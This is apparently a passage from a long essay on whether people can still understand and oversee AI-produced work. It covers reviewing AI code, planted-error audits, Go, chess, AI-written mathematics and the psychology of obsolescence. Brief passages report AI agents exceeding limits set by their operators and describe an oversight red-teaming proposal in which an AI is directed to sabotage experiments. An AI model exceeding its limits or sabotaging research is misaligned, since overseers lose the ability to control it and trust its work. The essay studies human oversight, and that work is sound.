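The study is compatible with an optimistic explanation, that AI writes decent code, automated reviewers catch many of its mistakes, and people's comments were never as useful as they thought. It is also compatible with slow damage, since He and colleagues say that their measures miss hidden defects, service failures, and code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have tended to label its safer changes as written by AI. Reviewing code also teaches people what is in the product. A company could lose this knowledge for years without having to undo more changes than usual, and discover the loss only when something breaks that AI can't repair.

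This company was keen on AI and put no limit on its developers' use of it, so other companies may have changed less. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits* found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. Research summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that many changes proposed by AI agents get no human review, and that people often guide the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds was about the same for both. People evidently can review AI's work more closely when they choose to, at least while they have time.

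### Generals, markets and machine interpreters

People already direct many things they don't understand. A general can command tanks and helicopters without knowing how to repair or fly them, and a chief executive can run a car company without knowing how to design a gearbox. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* connects Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity with the division of labour that Adam Smith and Charles Babbage described. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a vast set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of clerks, many of whom knew little more than how to add and subtract, did the sums. No one person surveyed all the steps, even though no machine was involved. People didn't lose control of the economy when pin factories divided up work in a similar way, so opacity alone doesn't make people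 powerless.

Optimists can add that people can ask a language model to explain what is going on, as many times as they need. Many software developers already do this. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of respondents used AI to understand a proposed change or to guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI's comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid. One developer described going to the exact place in the code that a comment referred to and coming to his own conclusion.

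His method works because the comment leads him to something he can check. He can look at line 40 if AI reports that it divides by zero, but he has nowhere in particular to look if AI reports no faults. Explanations from AI therefore help people much more with the problems AI reports than with the ones it misses or conceals. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That is a good result, since those bugs had already got past the company's checks, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

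Relying on explanations may also leave people less able to judge them. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Because the experiments tested people learning something new, an experienced engineer who asks AI to summarise a familiar program may lose much less, but her successor will still have to learn the program.

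The comparison with armies has a deeper problem, because armies, firms and markets consist of people. A general who can't fly a helicopter still knows that pilots get tired, want to go home, and fear roughly the same things he does. Ten thousand soldiers can't secretly change their plans overnight, because they would have to talk to one another and some would object or tell. A commander can therefore predict much of what his army will do without understanding its equipment. Pachocki warns that people can't assume AI will follow human principles by default or extend them to new situations as a person would. Many copies of one model may also share a blind spot, whereas three human inspectors are likely to have somewhat different ones.

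Speed makes it harder for people to direct these systems. AI agents have already exceeded the limits their operators set before anyone stepped in to stop them. Financial markets, where computers do much of the trading, have faced a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour, and regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. Nobody could have followed those trades as they happened. But the exchanges then adopted rules that automatically halt trading in a share if its price moves too far too fast. With these rules, people set a limit in advance on a system much faster than they were, and used a simple measure, the price, to tell when it had gone wrong.

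Similar limits should work for AI wherever people can identify a measurable sign of trouble, such as an agent's spending or the number of computers it contacts. They would work less well for a research agent whose results look excellent but are subtly wrong. The counter-reply does make the long record of generals and chief executives weaker evidence than it looks, because so much of what they knew was about other people, but it doesn't show that people can't direct fast and unfamiliar systems.

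People may also come to rely on AI to choose their aims. The Next Web reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choices of the next research step with those of human researchers, and that Claude's score rose from 51 to 64 per cent. Choosing the next step is different from deciding what the research is for, but a manager who finds that the AI usually picks the better experiment has good reason to accept its next suggestion. After many such suggestions, the research may have taken a direction that no person chose.

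### Planting errors

Researchers could find out whether people can still check AI's work by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Suppose a company puts known faults into one in twenty of the AI-written code changes its developers review, and gives some reviewers ten changes a day, others twenty and others forty. Some of the faults would need to be subtle, such as a program that does exactly what the request said but not what the person wanted. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the faults at ten a day and 75 per cent at forty, the extra volume does little harm. If they catch only 30 per cent at forty, their approval at that volume is mostly a formality. The company would have to remove the faults before they reached customers.

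A version with AI assistants would test the optimists' claim more directly. The company could plant some faults it knew the assistant would find and others it knew the assistant would miss. Reviewers who still caught many of the missed faults would be adding a check of their own, while reviewers who caught only what the assistant pointed out would not. Chan and colleagues, whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, have proposed a similar test called oversight red-teaming, in which a company would direct an AI system to undermine research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and see whether its usual oversight detected this. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated oversight rather than human understanding.

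Independent auditors would test understanding with an oral examination. They would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain, without help from AI, how it works, why they designed it that way and how it fails. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to hold back any system that depended on it until somebody could. A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If staff couldn't explain a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 projects at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of these, because the chance of missing them all is 0.75 to the power of 17, which is less than 0.01. If they couldn't explain one project in twenty, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance of finding one.

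The examiners would expect staff to explain a model's behavior only as well as the industry generally can, and the industry understands little about why models behave as they do. A company could pass every audit and still have the problem Pachocki describes, in which staff know exactly how they grew the system but don't understand the system itself. Passing would be good evidence that people could follow and check their own research, but much weaker evidence that they could predict what the resulting system would do.

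Testing whether people still set the aims is harder. A company could ask its research managers to rank some proposals before seeing the AI's ranking and others after. If they often disagreed with the AI in the first case and almost never in the second, they might be deferring to it or might have found its reasons convincing. To tell which, the company could put a deliberately poor proposal at the top of the AI's list and see how many managers moved it down.

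## What happened to people in fields where machines pulled ahead

Even people who keep the power to decide may lose interest in work that a machine does better. Few professions have much experience of being outperformed by machines, but machines have been stronger than chess players since the late 1990s and Go players since 2016. They began to pull ahead of mathematicians in the autumn of 2026.

### The man who lost to AlphaGo

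Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 international titles, played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, and won only the fourth. Soon afterwards he said that he now doubted moves he had thought were right, and that he "must study Go more" (quoted in Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*). He retired in 2019.

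Lee had seen Go as an art form and an extension of his own character, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*. He gave up because he thought AI was unbeatable and that he would always be second best. In 2024 he told the New York Times that losing had meant "my entire world was collapsing". Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol*, another account of that interview, reports him saying that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this has vanished since AI appeared. Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports a conversation from earlier that year, in which he compared the match to hitting a tennis ball against a wall and said that learning Go from AI feels like looking at the answer sheet.

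AlphaGo may not have been Lee Sedol's only reason for retiring. Kim's *Lee Sedol* quotes him in 2020 as saying it "influenced" his decision. By the time he retired at 36, younger Koreans had overtaken him and he had fallen out with the association that represents Korean professionals.

Lee Sedol now teaches at a science university in Ulsan. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis gave him a plaque at an event in Seoul marking the tenth anniversary of his match against AlphaGo (The Korea Times, *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match*, 2026). Lee said there that the match had made him realise "how narrow my perspective was" (Asia Economy, *Lee Sedol*, 2026). In July he told a forum of business leaders that only humans have conviction, philosophy and narrative, but warned that AI would widen social gaps (Jo, *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*, 2026). This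 is a much happier outcome than a collapsed world, but most people who fall behind a machine won't have the fame that Lee's match brought him.

A player who mainly wants to beat other people loses little when a program becomes stronger than all of them, because the program doesn't compete for his titles. A player who wants to discover what good Go is, or to make something nobody else could have made, loses much more. Lee seems to have been partly the second kind, so it isn't surprising that he took the defeat harder than his results alone would explain.

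### Better and bolder moves

Many of his colleagues studied the machines and improved. Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For each one, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both. The researchers scored each human decision by subtracting the difference from 100. If KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's move 52 per cent, the player scores 97.

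The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. The study adjusts for differences between players, so the rise isn't simply a result of weaker players dropping out.

Players also became more original. To measure this, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and subtracted the move's number from 60. A game that left known play at move 10 would score 50. This score should fall over time, because every new game adds to the stock of known sequences. It tended to fall until superhuman programs appeared, and then it jumped.

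Before then, the move that broke with known play was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.6 points and these new ones by about 1.1, narrowing the gap to less than 0.1.

Players do not seem to have improved only by memorising what the programs did. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when the researchers removed these, the rest had improved too. Players' replies also improved when an opponent departed from the machine's preferred line, as did their moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 machine moves to the record, dated just before the programs appeared, so that a move copied from a program would no longer count as new.

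These tests make pure copying unlikely. They don't prove that AI caused the whole improvement, because there was no comparison group of professionals without access to it. KataGo also rates the moves, and players who train with similar programs learn to choose moves it rates highly, although a program that can beat everyone is probably a good judge. The study doesn't refute Lee's complaint about the answer sheet either, since it didn't measure enjoyment and people can play better Go than ever while enjoying it less.

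It also doesn't cover people who never took up the game. Myongji University in South Korea, which had offered a degree in Go since the late 1990s, decided to stop admitting students to the program from 2025. This is a bad sign for Go, but it is hard to know how much AlphaGo contributed, because young Koreans had been leaving Go for video games long before 2016.

### Chess with an engine in every pocket

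In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a purpose-built computer about the size of two wardrobes, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. By the 2010s anyone with a smartphone could run Stockfish, a free chess program stronger than any human.

People kept watching humans play chess after engines became stronger, so the best moves can't be the only attraction. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had reached 100 million members. That figure counts accounts, many of them idle, and much of the growth came during the pandemic and after Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*. Free engines did not prevent the boom, though they probably didn't cause it.

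Chess engines may have made chess easier to watch. Broadcasts now show a bar beside the board with the engine's estimate of who is ahead, so a beginner can see that a grandmaster has blundered before the grandmaster notices. The best engines also play one another in long online championships, but far fewer people follow those. Engines don't get tired or nervous, and spectators want to see whether a tired person with two minutes left will stay calm.

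Human chess has survived partly because its organisers work to keep machines out. Audiences have less reason to care about the moves if they can't be sure a person chose them. Organisers search players for hidden devices, and Chess.com closes the accounts of people who use engines. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, whom he later accused of cheating. Niemann admitted having cheated online when he was younger but denied cheating at the board, and nobody has shown that he did.

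In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use chess engines. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws, and hardly anyone watches. Kasparov had hoped for something better from pairing people with computers, and in 1998 he began promoting contests in which each player had a computer's help. For some years these pairs, called centaurs, could beat an engine playing alone, but as engines improved, the human partner contributed less and less.

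Engines have also made ordinary chess worse in one way for professionals, who spend much of their time memorising openings that engines have worked out. Carlsen, who gave up his world title in 2023, has since promoted a version of the game that shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes most of this preparation useless. Players could change the rules because people chose what makes chess difficult, but mathematicians can't change the properties of prime numbers.

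### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced, with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 groups of open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one instruction to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

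Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) found that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a wrong sign had ruined an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that the company revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some serious errors. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten in Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

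About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean is much better than a tired referee at finding small errors in a long proof, such as a wrong sign. But it checks only that the argument proves the statement in the file, so somebody still has to check that this is the statement people care about. Suppose a file is meant to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but its author has accidentally defined a prime as any odd number. Lean will accept a correct proof that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and a careless reader will think the result is about primes.

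In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, didn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So anyone who studied the paper because a computer had approved the proof would have been reading an argument the computer hadn't checked.

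Lean also doesn't check whether a proof credits its sources. OpenAI released an earlier batch of results in August, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### A proof nobody has read

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published 17 million lines of code. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it the next day. The article also mentions hopes for "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone.

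Alpöge contributed a good deal, including a way of adapting a 1969 proof of a similar result, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He published no version for human readers because the machine's draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He added that his account of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

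*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a mathematician who had dreamed of solving the problem since he was a student. "It is natural to feel that this is an end," he wrote, describing the loss of "a principal guiding light", though he also called it the dawn of something far greater across science. He was praising his employer's product, but his sadness doesn't sound like advertising.

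Sutherland, who ran the check on his own computer, told Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he was "both very nervous and very excited". He also said that mathematicians have years of work ahead to explore the proof. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London regards the proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. She adds that mathematics was never only about proving results, and that building and understanding structures matters at least as much. The same summary reports that one of the October manuscripts has already helped the number theorist Dongryul Kim, because it proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture that spares him some technical difficulties. But he isn't sure that anyone understands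 the proof, and he finds this a very strange position to be in.

Others feel the change as a loss. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that the Japanese physicist Hal Tasaki had worked for nearly 40 years on a problem that two of the manuscripts claim to solve, and that he sees the release as a sign that mathematics and its neighbouring fields have reached a historic turning point. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* repeats a comparison made by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas, who likened the experience to that of a man who has spent his life learning to survive in a rainforest and then discovers a huge resort next door, with a helipad and heated pools. The man is as skilled as before and can still sleep under a tree if he likes, but he no longer needs to do so to survive.

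### Crumbs from the table

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described a similar situation in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000. It is written as a journal editorial, twenty-five years after anyone last submitted original research to the editors. Gene therapy has produced "metahumans", who do all the important science and share it among themselves in a way that ordinary people can't follow. Human scientists now interpret what the metahumans publish, take their inventions apart and try to work out what their laboratories are doing. The editorial defends this work against people who think it is a waste of time, partly because human interpreters might notice applications that the metahumans had no reason to look for.

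Mathematicians have begun to interpret results produced by AI. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry in May 2026, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, according to OpenAI's announcement. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. Interpreting may turn out to be satisfying work. Most people who teach Shakespeare don't consider their careers insignificant, even though they didn't write the plays.

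Nobody in Chiang's story has built a machine that interprets, so his interpreters are better off in that respect than real mathematicians. Alpöge already relied on a machine's summary of a machine's proof. Machines may also take over choosing the questions. Some of the October problems were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had thought of them. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this.

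But Chiang's scientists can't read the metahumans' work in the original, whereas the October manuscripts are in ordinary mathematical language, and many of their defects are those of bad writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". OpenAI says it will improve the exposition in future releases. If it does, some of what now seems beyond human understanding will turn out to have been badly explained.

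### What a rule can't protect

Chess is the most comforting of these cases but the least useful as a guide to paid work. Tournaments can ban engines because everyone involved wants to know which person is better, while someone who needs a drug or a theorem has no such reason to keep machines out. Chess players also lost nothing they needed when Stockfish found a better move, since their next game would start from the same position as always. But once a convincing proof is public, a person who has spent six years looking for one can no longer be the first to prove the theorem.

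This matters most to people at the beginning of a career. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said the October release had wiped out the whole research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. He did not say how many, and he was in a dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes result. A professor with a permanent post can spend the next decade working to understand machine proofs, but a student needs a thesis that is recognised as her own, and then an employer who will pay for work that a model might do in an afternoon.

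Mathematics departments could start giving doctorates and jobs for explaining a machine's proof, or for replacing a long machine proof with a short one. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, argued in an open letter in September that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If that purpose is human understanding, as Caraiani believes, machines have taken away less of it than the headlines suggest, because people can still enjoy coming to understand a proof they didn't find. But taxpayers fund mathematics partly for its uses, and they may not pay as many people to understand things that already work.

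When machines surpass people at an activity, it loses its point for those who wanted to be the best or the first, or to supply something others lacked, but keeps most of its point for those who wanted a contest or an understanding of their own. Most people who are good at something probably want several of these at once, which may be why Lee and Alpöge each sound unsure how they feel.

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who stayed in their field, or who were famous enough for reporters to follow when they left. A professional who quietly gave up Go in 2018 gave researchers no more moves to score. A gifted eighteen-year-old who chooses medicine over mathematics in 2027 won't appear in any survey of mathematicians. Universities could find some of these people by asking applicants which subjects they had considered and dropped, and by interviewing doctoral students who leave. They would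 need to start soon, while people still remember how students felt before October 2026, so that they can compare the answers with it.

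## What feeling obsolete does to people and societies

A weaver whose mill has closed, a translator who expects to lose her job next year, and a programmer who keeps his job while AI writes better code than he does might all say they feel obsolete. Only the weaver has lost her wages. The translator may sleep badly, and the programmer may be earning more than ever. Psychologists have studied people in the weaver's position for almost a century, but people in the programmer's position for only a few years. The best evidence is therefore about people who lost their income along with their work, unlike Vashti in Forster's story, who always had food and a hot bath.

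### The village with time on its hands

The most famous study of unemployment began as a plan to study leisure. According to Jeřábek's *Marienthal* (1997), Paul Lazarsfeld, a young researcher in Vienna, wanted to know what Austrian workers did with the free time their unions had just won. Otto Bauer, the leader of the socialist party, angrily told him that studying leisure was a parody in a country with chronic unemployment of 10 per cent. Lazarsfeld, Marie Jahoda and Hans Zeisel went instead to Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile works had all closed between July 1929 and February 1930, and published their findings in 1933.

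Their team did about 120 days of work there between December 1931 and May 1932. They kept a file on each of the 478 families, recorded 62 life histories, and collected menus, school essays and shop sales figures. Every researcher also had to help the villagers in some way, for example by giving sewing classes or free medical advice, which got the team into people's homes.

The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. The average library reader borrowed more than three books in 1929 but only 1.6 in 1931. A political newspaper lost 60 per cent of its subscriptions between 1927 and 1930, while a lighter paper lost 27 per cent. *The Marienthal investigation* (Oeser, 1939) reports that 88 of 100 men carried no watch and that people were late even for meals. The researchers judged 23 per cent of families to be unbroken, 69 per cent resigned and 8 per cent broken. The broken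 families had become apathetic and no longer looked after their children or kept up appearances.

This looks like the breakdown Keynes had predicted a year or two earlier. But families were living on about a quarter of their usual income, and on the day before the benefit payment half the schoolchildren had nothing for lunch or only dry bread. Hungry people may be listless whatever they think of their place in the world. Poverty explains why people cancelled newspapers better than why they stopped borrowing library books, but the team had no comparison village where people had lost their work and kept their pay. The researchers weren't detached observers either, since Clavey (2019) places the study within Austrian Marxist debates about the future of the working class. The weavers also hadn't been replaced by anyone better at weaving, and the mill would have needed them if it had reopened.

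### What a job supplies besides money

Jahoda later turned what she had seen into a theory, which *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* and *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* both summarise. The *manifest* function of a job is to earn money, which is the reason people give for having one. A job also has five *latent* functions that people seldom mention: it divides up the day and week, brings people into contact with others outside the family, gives them a share in a larger purpose, provides status and identity, and keeps them active. Jahoda thought that people who had followed timetables since kindergarten could not easily make their own after losing a job.

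Most of these don't require anyone to need the work. A choir that meets every Tuesday gives its members a timetable, company and something to do, and gives its soloists some status. This supports Bostrom's idea of a leisure culture. The larger purpose is harder to replace, because the singers may suspect that nobody would miss their concerts. If Jahoda was right, clubs and schools could supply much of what unemployed people lose, but would have more trouble making them feel needed.

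Later researchers measured the harm across many countries. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined 237 studies that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, against 16 per cent of employed people. Men suffered more than women, and manual workers more than office workers.

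Psychologists often express such a difference as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. Paul and Moser found an average *d* of 0.51. If distress follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen unemployed person would be more distressed than a randomly chosen employed person about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

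The effect may be smaller than that. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025) used only studies that followed people over time, 38 in all, and found a gap of 0.19. By the same calculation, the unemployed person would be the more distressed of the two only about 55 per cent of the time. Symptoms eased by a similar amount when people found work again. Sterud and colleagues rated the certainty of all this evidence as low. The estimates may differ because studies that surveyed people only once also count those who lost their jobs because they were already depressed, though Paul and Moser looked for this and thought it had only a weak effect.

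It is also hard to tell from these averages how much of the distress is about money. Paul and Moser found that unemployment did more harm in countries with weak unemployment protection, which suggests that money matters. But *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), which covered 104 studies, found no sign that the amount of benefit changed the effect on mental health. Countries with generous benefits differ from others in many ways, including how people there see the unemployed, so comparing countries is unlikely to settle the question.

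### Money, work and being needed

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues describe an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. One group received weekly cash, another received work that paid the same amount, and a third received neither. Psychological well-being improved substantially more among the people given work than among those given only cash, and 66 per cent of those with work were willing to continue for a while without pay. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that cash alone did not improve well-being, although each weekly payment was more than twice recipients' savings. The benefits of work were concentrated among men.

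This is good evidence that work can matter to people apart from the pay. However, it comes from people who had very little else to do, and work may matter less to those with hobbies, company and a way to get around. Cash has had better results elsewhere. A German pilot gave 122 people 1,200 euros a month for three years, and they became more satisfied with their lives without working noticeably less than a comparison group. Most of them already had jobs, so the pilot doesn't show what money would do for people whose work nobody wants.

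Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) discusses that pilot alongside a job guarantee in Marienthal itself, where a programme launched in 2020 offered work to long-term unemployed people. Kasy and Lehner (2023), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, paired similar participants and chose at random which of each pair would start first. Participants gained income and security, and reported more social contact, a clearer structure to the day, higher status and a stronger sense of collective purpose. Their physical health didn't change. Because the pay and the work came together, their effects can't be separated. But jobs created by government decision still gave people a sense of purpose, which is mildly encouraging for Altman's hope that future jobs that look fake to us will satisfy the people who do them.

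None of these experiments separates having something to do from being needed. Researchers could separate them by recruiting volunteers who had lost their jobs to AI and paying half of them 60 per cent of their old wage and the other half 100 per cent. Within each half, a third would have no task, a third would knowingly redo a task that AI had already done, and a third would do a task whose results somebody was waiting for. Comparing the two halves would measure the effect of income. Comparing people who had no task with those who had a redundant one would measure the effect of activity and company, and comparing those who had a redundant task with those who had a useful one would measure the effect of being needed.

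To measure standing, the researchers would also have to ask neighbours and relatives how much they respected each volunteer, because a person can be useful without being respected. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people for a good chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For an effect of 0.2, that is 400 people in each of six groups, or 2,400 in total, about three times as many as took part in Bangladesh.

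### Losing a job to a robot

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that employees tend to be less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people. This is close to the opposite of what Anders thought, that people feel ashamed in front of machines, and of the assumption behind much of the fear of irrelevance, that being outdone by a machine is especially humiliating. The research consisted of 11 studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). In the basic version, participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its staff with either new employees or robots. Some read it as observers, and others imagined that their own job was at stake.

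*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67 per cent of people considering someone else's dismissal preferred that the firm hire another person rather than use a robot, but only 40 per cent of those imagining their own dismissal did. People compare themselves with robots less than with other people, so losing to a robot does less damage to their self-worth. A clerk replaced by another clerk may conclude that she wasn't good enough, but if software replaces her, she can tell herself that nobody could have kept up.

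The same participants saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told the Rotterdam School of Management (2019) that people realise the gap between themselves and a robot may be permanent. By contrast, a clerk who loses a job to another clerk can retrain and compete again. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) reports that when people thought about their own jobs, the threat to their self-worth mattered more to them than the economic threat.

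The fear of irrelevance may contain two worries, one about worth and one about income, that AI affects in opposite ways. People who lose their work to AI may need less reassurance about their worth and more help with their income than people who lose it to a colleague. If AI replaced nearly everyone, there would be even fewer successful colleagues to envy. That offers limited comfort, since most families in Marienthal lost their livelihood together and the village was still miserable.

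Participants in the experiments chose between two bad outcomes, so preferring to be replaced by a robot doesn't mean that being replaced by one is painless. Most participants only imagined losing their jobs, though people who had recently lost theirs showed the same pattern. The results also date from 2019, when few people had talked with a machine that could reply fluently. People may start to compare themselves with AI if it seems more human. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who saw a humanlike mind in a machine came to think of real employees as less human and treated them worse. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities that no human has. A chatbot that talks like a colleague might therefore hurt people's self-worth more than a robot arm does, but the robot experiments didn't test this.

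### Waiting to be replaced

People who expect to lose their work are harder to study because they may be right. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* found that younger and better-paid workers were more likely to think that a smart machine would take over some of their tasks, while union members were less likely to. Younger workers' greater worry may be justified, because they have more working years in which the prediction could come true. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's possible effects on workers, reports that people who see AI as a bigger threat to their jobs are less happy, but being unhappy may also make people more likely to believe in a threat.

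In September 2025, McNamara and Thornton, two psychiatrists in Florida, proposed a name for this kind of distress in *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*. They describe patients who might see a doctor about insomnia or anxiety and turn out to be afraid of becoming obsolete. The paper contains no patient data. It offers a questionnaire with five statements, such as "I feel that my skills are becoming obsolete due to new technologies", each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 10 or more may indicate distress worth exploring. McNamara and Thornton say nobody has validated the questionnaire and other researchers still need to set a proper threshold.

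Somebody who chooses the middle answer to all five statements scores exactly 10. A translator who has read the news and correctly expects to lose her job could easily score higher and still sleep well. The questionnaire might pick out people with accurate expectations as often as people who need treatment. McNamara and Thornton accept that such fears can be a legitimate response to real change, and their advice to take the patient's worry seriously is sensible whether or not the condition exists. For now, AIRD is a suggestion for research, and doctors can't use it as a diagnosis.

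A year later, a broader review by the psychiatrist Jo, *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. Jo treats worry about AI as a source of stress that can make existing problems worse, and says there is little evidence that it causes mental illness. She distinguishes worries about keeping up, losing a job or role, losing control to systems nobody can explain, the boundary between people and machines, and catastrophe. She thinks all of them involve a weaker sense of agency, and recommends treatment that restores perceived control, a person's belief that their own actions affect what happens to them.

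The figures behind this are modest. Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which stress about technology accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in anxiety and slightly less of the variation in depressive symptoms. The study measured everyone once and asked about technology in general rather than AI specifically. Jo also reports that people over 60 and retirees were particularly anxious about AI. Retirees have no job to lose, so fear of unemployment can't explain their anxiety, though unfamiliarity with the technology might.

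People have already lost some control at work. In many companies, software now assigns shifts, times deliveries and rates staff. In *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*, employees who felt that algorithms managed them tended to report less autonomy, more fear of replacement by AI and worse health. As with the Romanian figures, this is an association, and bad employers could be responsible for all of it.

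### Keeping the job and feeling surpassed

The programmer in the opening example has lost no income, so his experience is the closest to pure irrelevance, but research on people like him mostly measures something slightly different from feeling irrelevant. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) reports four experiments by Suqing Wu and co-authors with 3,500 participants, who wrote texts such as emails and a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone, while others did both without help. After working with ChatGPT, people reported an 11 per cent drop in intrinsic motivation, meaning the wish to do a task for its own sake, and a 20 per cent rise in boredom.

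The researchers think people felt disconnected from the work because they weren't fully in charge of the result. People may also have found working without AI tedious after using it, without feeling inferior to it. Participants rated their own feelings after short tasks that weren't very interesting to begin with, so the experiments don't show how a novelist feels after two years of working alongside an AI that writes better.

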